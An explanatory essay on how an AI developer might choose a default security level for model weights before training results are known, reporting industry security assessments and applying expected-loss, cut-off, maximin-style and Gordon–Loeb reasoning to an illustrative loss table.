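# Choosing a default security level for AI model weights before training results are known: expected loss, maximin, minimax regret and ambiguity aversion

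## Model weights, security levels and a decision made in advance

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them, often over months, until the model performs well, and the model's abilities depend on them. Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model, so developers of advanced AI guard them against theft. How much protection the weights need depends on how dangerous the model would be in a thief's hands, which the developer learns only after training. The developer therefore needs a default security level, which applies to a training run until evidence about the finished model justifies a different one.

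Choosing a default level is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the consequences are uncertain. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and a developer who applies them to the same costs and dangers can get different answers.

### What a thief gains

Developers usually keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers send requests. They can then filter requests, keep records, ban a customer or withdraw the model, but none of these controls apply to a stolen copy. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, theft would let hostile groups run the models without some of the safety mechanisms and without any developer oversight. Other safeguards, such as a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, are part of the weights, but a thief can weaken them with further training.

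Nobody can undo the theft. Stolen weights go on working whatever the developer does to its own copy, unlike a stolen card, which a bank can cancel, or a leaked password, which a company can change. The thief can also pass the weights on. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for a long time.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential for sending requests to a developer's models. The key gave access to several models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, including Mythos Preview, which was accessible for roughly two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own account, says that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never reached the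 weights. If they had copied them, the same quick response would only have prevented further copying.

### The five security levels

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a five-level scale for protecting model weights. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system at that level is likely to stop.

| Level | Attackers that the level should stop |
|---|---|
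| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack many targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

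A system at one level should also stop the attackers defined for lower levels. The scale covers every route to the weights, digital or physical (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The step from SL4 to SL5 is larger than it looks in the table. RAND describes the SL4 attacker as roughly a hundred specialists with a year and up to $10 million for a single operation. Its SL5 attacker has a thousand specialists, who are years ahead of public knowledge, and up to $1 billion.

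The word "probably" in these definitions means that no level guarantees an outcome. A developer at SL5 may still lose its weights, and a developer at SL3 may keep them for years because no state makes a serious attempt to steal them. The scale ranks protections but does not give the probability of theft at each level, so a developer that wants to compare levels has to estimate those probabilities separately.

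### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

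Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection has some force on whether the company is at SL3 or slightly below it, because that depends on controls outsiders cannot see. It has much less force on whether the company could stop a capable state, since Anthropic had already conceded in August that it could not.

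The concession appears in an appendix to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic wrote that its current protections target cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, as are states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher standard. Faisal notes that Anthropic also said it was investing heavily to meet it. RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so a gap on sophisticated insiders is consistent with a rating just short of that level.

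Anthropic listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, which slow the removal of very large files, and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The company redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. Readers of the public version therefore cannot tell how strong the protection is, and RAND's reviewers had a similar problem.

The appendix also gives reasons to expect the task to get harder:

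- New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try.
- Models improve faster than defences mature, and the attackers they attract become more sophisticated.
- Developers are closing the legitimate routes to a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly and by making it harder to train an imitation on a model's answers. Theft then looks better by comparison.

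If Anthropic is right, the probability of theft at any fixed security level rises over time, and an estimate based on past attacks will tend to be too low.

### Why the level comes before the evidence

Weights are worth stealing long before a model's release. During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a fault does not destroy months of work. A late checkpoint has most of the finished model's abilities. When training ends, staff start to use the model, so more people and programs work with the machines that hold it.

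Public release may come much later, or never. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff already used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, but that the company had no plans to release. A security level that took effect only at release would not have covered that model.

Testing lags behind this internal use. Anthropic reviews a model before its staff adopt it, and it first gave Model 2 a limited trial in places with better controls. But the review is short and consists mostly of discussions among key people, and most or all of its evidence comes from older checkpoints, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August report. By December the company had also created a 14-day interval before anyone may use a newly trained frontier model for research, according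 to *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026). The interval gives testers time but does not protect the weights, which are on servers throughout.

Test results can also differ on how much a model has improved. Model 2 came out only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. It did considerably better on a test of diagnosing past problems from Anthropic's own work, solving 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi guesses that the index understates the model's capability, because Anthropic built the model for internal tasks and may not have bothered with general skills. So a developer can have a finished model and a set of scores and still be unsure of the capability outcome, meaning how capable the model is, and so how dangerous it would be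 if stolen.

All this would matter less if a developer could raise its security quickly. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's list of what the companies would need, which includes isolating systems from external networks, tighter control of the supply chain and less access for employees. Changes like these affect buildings, hardware contracts and daily work, and the highest level takes years to reach. They could also slow the development of the models, which is a large part of why developers do not adopt the highest level.

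If a developer sets the security level too high, it can relax the level once tests show that the model is fairly harmless, but it loses the money and time already spent. If it sets the level too low, it can raise the level later, but that won't undo a theft that has already happened. This is a reason to count the full harm of an early theft, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing one. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. Whether they spend too little depends partly on how one weighs a danger of unknown likelihood against a certain expense.

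### Options, outcomes and losses

Decision theory separates what the developer controls from what it does not. The options are the security levels. The outcomes are the possible capability outcomes, from a model barely more dangerous than those already in circulation to one that could do grave damage in the wrong hands. Each pairing of an option with an outcome has a loss:

L(a, s) = C(a) + p(a) × H(s)

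Here *a* is the security level and *s* is the capability outcome. C(a) is the cost of the level, p(a) is the probability of theft at that level, and H(s) is the harm a theft would cause given that capability outcome. The formula already averages over whether a theft happens, so the capability outcome is the only remaining uncertainty.

It measures cost and harm in the same unit, usually money, which is awkward when the harm includes deaths. It also assumes that the probability of theft depends only on the security level, whereas Anthropic's reasoning implies that a more capable model would attract more determined thieves. A fuller version would use p(a, s), and the comparisons below would work the same way, with messier arithmetic.

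How a developer should treat the capability outcome depends on whether it faces risk or ambiguity. Under risk, it knows the probability of each outcome but not which one will occur, like a roulette player. Under ambiguity, it does not know which probabilities are right. Forecasts of AI capability lie somewhere between the two, probably nearer to ambiguity. Past models give a trend, and thezvi notes that the Opus models stayed on the extrapolated line on Anthropic's index, but Mythos landed several months ahead of it. One jump in a short series is not enough to tell how often jumps happen or how large they can get. Two competent forecasters could therefore study the same record and put very different probabilities on an exceptionally dangerous model without either making an identifiable error.

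### Dominance, and why it leaves the choice open

A developer can rule out some security levels without a forecast. One level dominates another if its loss is no greater in any outcome and smaller in at least one. The developer has no reason to choose the dominated level, whatever probabilities it assigns to the outcomes.

Take a lower and a higher level, and suppose that the higher one costs ΔC more and reduces the probability of theft by Δp. It gives the smaller loss when the harm it prevents on average exceeds its extra cost:

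Δp × H(s) > ΔC, or equivalently H(s) > ΔC / Δp

The ratio on the right is the cut-off, the harm at which the next security level becomes worth its extra cost. The higher level dominates if the harm is above the cut-off in every outcome, and the lower level dominates if the harm is below it in every outcome. The lower level also dominates when the higher one costs more and makes theft no less likely. Neither level dominates when the harm is above the cut-off in some outcomes and below it in others. This will often be true of a frontier training run, because its possible results differ so much in how dangerous they are.

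This reasoning assumes that the choice of security level does not change how capable the model turns out to be. If strict isolation only delays the model, the developer can count the delay as part of the loss from isolation. But if isolation led to a weaker model, comparing losses outcome by outcome could be misleading, because the developer's choice would affect how likely each outcome was.

Among the levels that survive, no rule can give the smallest loss in every outcome. When neither of two levels dominates and their losses differ, each is better somewhere, and a rule has to pick one before anyone knows which outcome will arrive. A developer that chose the higher level will look wasteful if the model proves mild, and one that chose the lower level will look reckless if it does not. Hindsight about one training run therefore cannot show that a rule was wrong. Developers can instead compare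 rules by the information each requires and by how each performs over many cases. There are four main families:

- The expected-loss rule chooses the level with the lowest probability-weighted average loss.
- The maximin rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, chooses the level whose worst outcome is least bad.
- The minimax-regret rule, from the statistician Leonard Savage, chooses the level whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the loss suffered minus the loss the best available level would have given in that same outcome.
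- Ambiguity-averse rules work with several forecasts at once and give extra weight to those under which a level does badly.

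## The loss table: costs, theft, harm and a worked example

Each of these rules starts from the same table. It has a row for every security level, a column for every capability outcome and a loss in every cell, which comes from the loss formula:

L(a, s) = C(a) + p(a) × H(s)

The loss is the cost of the security level plus the probability of theft times the harm a theft would do. If a level costs 3 and leaves a 30% chance of a theft that would do 100 of harm, the loss is 3 + 0.30 × 100 = 33. The developer pays the 3 whether or not anyone steals the weights. The other 30 is the average harm, since the actual harm is 100 if the weights are stolen and zero if they aren't.

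Developers can measure some of the costs, but they have to rely on expert judgement for the probability of theft and can do little more than guess at the harm.

### What strong security costs

Companies rarely publish what they spend on protecting weights. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains one of the few figures. Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and closely related tasks under its ASL-3 security standard, which is close to SL3. This staffing forecast omits any productivity that other employees lose by working under tighter rules.

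*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal for a US government programme, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo was also the first author of the RAND (2024) study that defined the five levels. The estimate has no breakdown, so it is useful only as an order of magnitude. The facilities would also serve many training runs, so a single run should account for only part of the cost.

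*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed description of what this money would buy. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading developers. Their design puts model development on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in "weight enclaves" within that network, and each enclave must fit inside a single facility. Only tested, cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot run commands interactively. The rooms block radio emissions, and nobody may be in them alone.

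The design also caps how fast data can leave an enclave, using hardware that an intruder cannot reconfigure remotely. This works because weights are very large and most model outputs are small. Copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, and about 230 days at a tenth of that speed. The cap slows a thief even if nobody notices the attack. It fails if the developer's legitimate traffic is about as large as the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues say such a developer would need other controls.

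The same cap applies to legitimate transfers. Some training runs use several data centres that must exchange large updates during training. Under the draft, staff would have to carry any transfer above the limit between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make such training infeasible and list the problem as an open question.

Much of the burden of strong security is therefore lost time. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage considers the direct expense less important than the slowdown. Fewer employees can contribute to a project when fewer can use the weights, and fewer people look at each problem when teams cannot share findings. When Brundage wrote in 2025, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that slowed research by 50% would be untenable for a company acting alone. Most single measures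 would slow research far less, but introducing them all at once would badly hurt a company. Brundage still thinks the weights of the most capable models are worth protecting, and expects shared research to reduce the burden of doing so.

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) predicted that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would reduce productivity by an unacceptable amount. The talk also left open whether a developer could keep running a model for its users at SL5. The later draft provides for internal use of a model but has no publicly accessible components. SL5 would therefore cost a company that depends on selling access to its best model much more than one that uses the model mainly for its own research, the main use the draft is designed for.

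Nobody in this debate has measured the slowdown. The newsletter ailabwatch also names slower development as the main cost of SL5, but presents this as an impression from conversations with security people. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the costs and benefits of the most disruptive measures at SL4 and SL5. The cost of SL5 is probably the least certain of the four in the example below.

### How long the higher levels take

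A developer cannot reach SL5 at short notice. The 2026 draft covers only measures that need years of planning, such as special buildings and security features that chip makers must build into their chips. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The developer therefore pays for preparation early and pays the remaining cost only if it activates SL5.

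Other estimates of the lead time vary with what their authors assume:

- RAND judged in 2024 that developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. Defences against the most capable attackers might take five years, and SL5 was "currently not possible".
- ailabwatch thinks that doing it in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.
- Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, allows about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5. That scenario includes a top-priority government effort and AI systems with superhuman skill in cybersecurity.

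If tests after training reveal a dangerous capability, the weights stay at the old security level until the new one is ready, and even six months is a long time to leave them there. Nevo suggests that small pilot facilities could house models in an emergency if they turn out after training to need protection. These facilities would shorten the exposure but could not replace a good default level. They could run models but not pretrain them, so the weights would already have spent the training run somewhere less secure.

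### How likely theft is

There are far too few known thefts of model weights to estimate the probability of theft at each security level from past cases, even if leaks are counted as thefts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

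The short record is also weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who copies weights for its own use has a strong reason to hide the theft.

RAND relied on expert judgement instead. Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 ways of attacking weights and scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is roughly the middle of the opinions they heard. The scores describe the chance that a single operation gets closer to the weights at an average technology company with only basic defences. They are not probabilities of theft from a developer at SL3 or SL4, which also depend on how many attackers try, how many steps they need and how well the defences work together.

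Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates but within reach of states, so a developer could stop every criminal group and still have no defence against some of the methods a state would use. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but differed a great deal about states. Some thought SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

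Dean defines each security level as a 95% chance of withstanding one attempt, by the attacker the level is designed for, to steal the weights in under two months. The 95% is a stipulation. If ten such attackers each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops on whether a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030, and reads their strong consensus as a sign that current security is far from stopping states. The poll is better evidence of what specialists fear than of how the probability of theft changes from one level to the next.

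Attackers may also respond to the defences they see. In the model of *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender moves first and chooses how fast to discover and repair flaws. Once the product of the two rates reaches a threshold, attacking is no longer worthwhile, and further defence does not reduce the loss. If weight theft works like this, the probability of theft drops sharply at one point on the scale and hardly changes elsewhere. A security level just short of that point would be much worse value than the next one up. But the developer does not know where the point is, and it may be very high for a state that sees the model as strategically valuable. Even the cheapest way to deter an attack can cost more than the losses it prevents.

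### How much harm theft would do

Harm is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate. The developer does not yet know how capable the model will be, and even if it did, it would have no record of what thieves do with such a model. They could remove the safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, weapons research or a competing AI programme, and the developer has to guess the harm from each use separately.

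The formula should count only the harm that the theft adds. If a thief could get similar abilities from a freely available model, or from a rival with weaker security, stealing these weights adds less harm. The harm should also include damage to people outside the company if the aim is to choose the security level that is best for everyone. The example below counts harm to everyone.

### The worked example

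The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real developer. The costs rise steeply towards SL5, in line with the evidence. The example also assumes that each step up the scale reduces the probability of theft by less than the one before, first by 30 percentage points, then 20, then 8.

The model may turn out to be ordinary, serious or extreme, with a harm of 5, 100 or 500 if someone steals it. The theft probabilities cover all attempts by all attackers while the default level is in force. The example leaves out SL1, which leading developers passed long ago. Bold type marks the smallest loss for each outcome.

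| Level | Cost | Probability of theft | Loss: ordinary model (harm 5) | Loss: serious model (harm 100) | Loss: extreme model (harm 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 1 | 0.60 | **4** | 61 | 301 |
| SL3 | 3 | 0.30 | 4.5 | 33 | 153 |
| SL4 | 10 | 0.10 | 10.5 | **20** | 60 |
| SL5 | 40 | 0.02 | 40.1 | 42 | **50** |

The unit is arbitrary, because multiplying every cost and harm by the same factor doesn't change how the losses compare. With a unit of $1 billion, SL5 would cost $40 billion, which is in Nevo's range, but SL2 would cost $1 billion, which is surely too much. The example also includes all four levels as options, but no developer can choose SL5 today, so the table suits a training run some years from now or a developer that has already prepared.

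Most of the loss in the SL5 row is the 40 that the developer pays in advance for security. Theft is then unlikely, so the loss rises only from 40.1 to 50 as the harm goes from 5 to 500. In the SL2 row, most of the loss comes from expected harm, and it rises from 4 for an ordinary model to 301 for an extreme one.

No level dominates another. SL2 is best for an ordinary model, SL4 for a serious one and SL5 for an extreme one, so none of those three can be dominated. SL3 is never the best, but no other level dominates it, because SL2 has a larger loss if the model is serious or extreme, and SL4 and SL5 have larger losses if it is ordinary.

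A developer that strongly expects an ordinary model, but isn't sure of it, could sensibly choose SL3 as a hedge, even though that choice is certain to look wrong afterwards. Compared with SL2, SL3 raises the developer's loss by only 0.5 if the model is ordinary, and lowers it by 28 if the model is serious and by 148 if it is extreme. Compared with SL4, SL3 lowers the loss by 6 in the ordinary case but raises it by 13 in the serious case and by 93 in the extreme one.

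### The cut-offs

If the developer knew the harm, it could find the best level by asking whether each step up the scale was worth its price. The cut-off for each step is its extra cost, ΔC, divided by Δp, the reduction in the probability of theft:

| Step | Extra cost | Reduction in theft probability | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 to SL3 | 2 | 0.30 | 6.7 |
| SL3 to SL4 | 7 | 0.20 | 35 |
| SL4 to SL5 | 30 | 0.08 | 375 |

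SL2 is best if the harm is below 6.7, SL3 between 6.7 and 35, SL4 between 35 and 375, and SL5 above 375. None of the three possible harms in the example (5, 100 and 500) is in SL3's range, but a weighted average of them can be, so SL3 can be a good choice for a developer that doesn't know which harm it faces.

The cut-offs rise because protection gets more expensive. Each unit spent on the step to SL3 reduces the probability of theft by 15 percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a percentage point on the step to SL5.

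*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar threshold for companies that use AI in their business and can spend any amount on defending it. In that model, θ is the AI's capability and λ is the size of the loss from a breach. If λθ is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing on dedicated defence. Above that, it should spend √(λθ) − 1 per unit of AI it uses, which is 1 if λθ is 4 and 9 if λθ is 100. The best spending therefore grows more slowly than the danger. A developer choosing among RAND's levels has to move in large steps, so in the example it would choose SL4 whether the harm was 40 or 370.

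Harm affects the choice only through Δp, because expected harm common to both levels cancels out when the developer compares them. With an extreme model, which could do 500 of harm, the expected harm from theft is 50 at SL4 and 10 at SL5. SL5 therefore prevents 40 of expected harm and costs 30 more, so it is better by 10. If thieves were equally likely to succeed at both levels, the developer should choose the cheaper one however dangerous the model was.

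The disagreement among RAND's experts therefore matters as much as any disagreement about capability. If SL5 left a 4% chance of theft instead of 2%, its cut-off would rise from 375 to 500, and SL4 and SL5 would tie for an extreme model, with a loss of 60 each. If the chance were any higher, SL4 would dominate SL5. The experts who doubt that anything stops a determined state are in effect predicting this. Two percentage points are well within the error of any current estimate, so the case for SL5 in the example is fragile even when the developer knows that the model is extreme. If SL3 measures already stopped as many thieves as SL4, as the most optimistic experts might expect, the step to SL4 would add 7 to the developer's costs without making theft less likely.

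The choice also depends on whose harm the developer counts. Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the damage from a compromised system, and that competition puts any company at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security when its rivals do not. A developer that counted one tenth of the harm would value the harm in the three outcomes at 0.5, 10 and 50. Even if it knew the outcome in advance, it would choose SL2, SL3 and SL4 respectively, whereas it would choose SL2, SL4 and SL5 if it counted all the harm. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. It draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, though several of its authors work for firms that sell security services and disclose that they could benefit.

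Preparation changes the cut-offs too. Suppose a developer or a government has already spent 20 of the 40 that SL5 costs on buildings and hardware that have no other use. Only the remaining 20 counts when the developer chooses a level, so the cut-off for SL5 falls from 375 to (20 − 10) / 0.08 = 125. For a serious model, the loss from here on would be nearly the same at both levels, 22 at SL5 and 20 at SL4. Someone still has to decide whether to spend the first 20, years earlier and with even less idea of how capable the model will be.

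## Minimising expected loss

A developer that cannot know the harm in advance may still have a view on how likely each capability outcome is. To apply the expected-loss rule, it multiplies the loss in each outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results for each security level and chooses the level with the smallest total:

Expected loss of a = Σ P(s) × L(a, s)

Suppose the developer in the illustrative example assigns a probability of 0.90 to an ordinary model, 0.09 to a serious one and 0.01 to an extreme one. The expected loss at SL3 is then 0.90 × 4.5 + 0.09 × 33 + 0.01 × 153 = 8.55. The table compares this optimistic forecast with a pessimistic one of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Bold type marks the smallest expected loss.

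| Level | Expected loss, optimistic forecast (illustrative) | Expected loss, pessimistic forecast (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 12.10 | 45.10 |
| SL3 | **8.55** | 25.05 |
| SL4 | 11.85 | **17.35** |
| SL5 | 40.37 | 41.47 |

The developer should choose SL3, as a hedge, under the optimistic forecast and SL4 under the pessimistic one.

Because the loss at each level rises linearly with the harm, the developer can compare the expected harm with the cut-offs instead of calculating the expected loss at every level. The expected harm under the optimistic forecast is 0.90 × 5 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 500 = 18.5, which is between the cut-offs of 6.7 and 35, so SL3 minimises expected loss. The expected harm under the pessimistic forecast is 73.5, which is between 35 and 375, so SL4 minimises expected loss.

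Even a small probability of an extreme model can greatly affect expected loss. In the optimistic forecast, the 1% chance of an extreme model adds 5 to the average harm, more than the 4.5 added by the 90% chance of an ordinary one. If the developer keeps the probability of a serious model at 9% and moves probability from ordinary to extreme, SL4 becomes the best choice once the probability of an extreme model reaches about 4.3%, and SL5 becomes the best only at about 73%.

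The same arithmetic can be used to value better forecasting. A developer that could learn the outcome before choosing would pick the level with the lowest loss each time. Under the optimistic forecast, its average loss would be 5.9, so perfect foresight would be worth 8.55 − 5.9 = 2.65, slightly more than the cost of moving from SL2 to SL3.

### Savage's axioms

It is not obvious why a developer should care about an average. A casino can rely on its losses averaging out over many bets, but a developer may face an extreme model only once. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage gave a justification that does not depend on repetition. He listed conditions, or axioms, that a consistent person's preferences should meet, and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if by expected value. *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out six of them,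 which in plain words are:

- The person can rank any two options, and the rankings do not go in circles.
- If two options give the same result in some outcome, that shared result does not affect the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- A better result is better whichever outcome it comes with.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
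- The person prefers at least one option to another.
- Adding a very bad result to an option does not reverse a preference if the result is improbable enough.

Such a person's preferences determine a single set of probabilities and a scale for how good or bad each result is. The probabilities come from choices between bets. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize must think heads more likely.

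Savage's scale measures how bad a result is for the person choosing, which need not be proportional to money. Minimising the average monetary loss is right only if a loss of 200 is exactly twice as bad as a loss of 100. Suppose instead that badness rises with the square of the loss, and that we square the losses with and without a theft separately before averaging. Under the optimistic forecast, the average badness is then 479 at SL4 and 1,069 at SL3 (illustrative numbers), so the developer should choose SL4. A developer can therefore obey all of Savage's axioms and still be much more cautious than one who minimises the average monetary loss.

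Many people break the sure-thing principle, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Option A pays $2,400 for any ticket. Option B pays nothing for ticket 1, $2,500 for tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 for the rest. Many people choose A. If both options instead pay nothing for tickets 35 to 100, many of the same people switch to B, even though both options lose the same $2,400 on the same tickets. A developer shows a similar attachment to certainty if it would pay far more to cut the probability of theft from 8% to zero than from 60% to 52%. Under the expected-loss rule, the two cuts are worth the same.

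Some people object to the last axiom because they think no chance of a catastrophe is small enough to accept. *Decision Theory* replies that many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death. This example rebuts the claim that no risk is ever acceptable, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether its own risk is tiny.

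### Covering a fraction of the forecast

If a developer could adjust security continuously, its problem would resemble one from inventory theory, in which a newspaper seller has to order copies before knowing the demand. The seller loses a sale for each copy too few and wastes money on each copy too many. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) gives the standard solution, which depends only on the demand forecast and the ratio of these two costs.

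For a developer, "demand" is the level of protection that the finished model turns out to need. Suppose each level of shortfall costs u and each level of excess costs o. Raising the default slightly saves u per level if the model needs more protection than it has, and wastes o per level if it does not. Let F be the probability that the current default is already enough. Raising it further is worthwhile as long as (1 − F) × u is greater than F × o, so the best default is the one at which

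F = u / (u + o)

If each level of shortfall causes nine times as much loss as each level of excess, F is 9/10, and the developer should choose the 90th percentile of its forecast. If the two losses were equal, it should choose the median. A developer with an unbiased forecast can therefore choose a default above the most likely need. It expects to overspend in most training runs, and accepts this because the occasional shortfall causes so much more loss.

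In the illustrative example, the pessimistic forecast is a 70% chance that the model needs SL2, a 20% chance that it needs SL4 and a 10% chance that it needs SL5. SL2 is the most likely need, but SL4 is the lowest level that covers 90% of the forecast, so SL4 and SL5 tie under the formula at a ratio of exactly nine to one. In the loss table, however, the expected loss is 17.35 for SL4 and 41.47 for SL5. The table gives a different result because the formula assumes that every extra level is equally expensive, which is not true in the example. The formula explains why the default should be above the most likely need, but a developer choosing among RAND's levels should use the table.

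A more uncertain forecast also raises the default if too little security does more harm than too much. With a bell-shaped forecast, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the middle, so doubling the standard deviation doubles that margin. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used expert estimates to simulate nine kinds of AI-assisted attack at three levels of AI capability. The spread of the estimated annual risk grew with capability in almost every case. If forecasts for weight security follow the same pattern, the margin should be largest for the most ambitious training runs.

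If the worst tenth of a forecast becomes even worse, its average also gets worse, but percentiles outside that tenth don't change. With a fat tail, extreme cases can dominate the average or even make it infinite.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, applied expected loss to a company's security budget. An attack succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing extra. The potential loss, L, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. Spending an amount z lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), and the company chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

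[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

When the cut-off test is applied in very small steps, the company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that extra spending always helps, that each dollar helps less than the one before, and that no budget buys perfect security. For two families of breach function S, they proved that the best budget is below 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the loss the company would expect without the extra spending.

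One of these families is S = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. If β = 1, α = 0.00001, the potential loss is $400,000 and an attack is certain to succeed without extra protection, the best budget is $100,000, which halves the probability of a breach. This budget is 25% of the expected loss without extra protection, the highest share the best budget can reach when β is 1.

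The other family is S = v^(αz + 1). In this family, a very vulnerable system may not be worth protecting at all, because a given sum barely reduces the danger. Some RAND experts doubt that anything can stop a determined state. If they are right, a developer facing such a state would be in this position.

The 37% figure is not a general ceiling. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) constructs breach functions that meet all the original conditions but justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one smoothness condition allows the figure to get arbitrarily close to 100%. Some authors have nonetheless treated 37% as a general limit. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations that use AI agents to keep their spending on controls below about a third of the expected harm, and regards anything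 above that as over-insurance.

Willemson assumed that a large enough budget, b, removes the threat completely: S = v(1 − z/b)^k. As spending, z, approaches b, each dollar removes a growing share of the remaining danger, so it can be worth spending much more than Gordon and Loeb's examples suggest. Later proofs showed that the 37% ceiling does hold if that share never grows. Nobody knows which pattern fits the theft of model weights. Willemson also saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families described a real system.

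The ceiling can also fail simply because security levels come in large steps. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that their result assumes there are no such steps. In the illustrative example, suppose the harm is known to be 36, just above the point where SL4 becomes the best level. SL4 costs 9 more than SL2, which is 42% of the expected harm at SL2 (0.60 × 36 = 21.6). A developer that obeyed the 37% ceiling would stop at SL3 and have a slightly larger expected loss.

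Attackers who react to defences weaken the ceiling further. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a rational attacker who chooses how much effort to make, and the defender's best budget can be as high as the entire potential loss. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, kept the original breach functions but let attacks arrive in bursts, as they often do after someone discovers a flaw. Spending that responded to each burst did better than a fixed budget. A developer could add monitoring or staff during a burst, but could not build an SL5 facility in that time.

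Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because they thought it unrealistic to assume risk neutrality in those cases. The theft of an extreme model's weights could belong in both categories. For this decision, Gordon and Loeb's model is useful mainly for its rule that spending should stop when another dollar would reduce expected loss by less than a dollar. Its 37% limit is a poor guide to the budget.

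### Whether the probabilities are credible

All these methods need credible probabilities, which critics doubt anyone has. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published chart.

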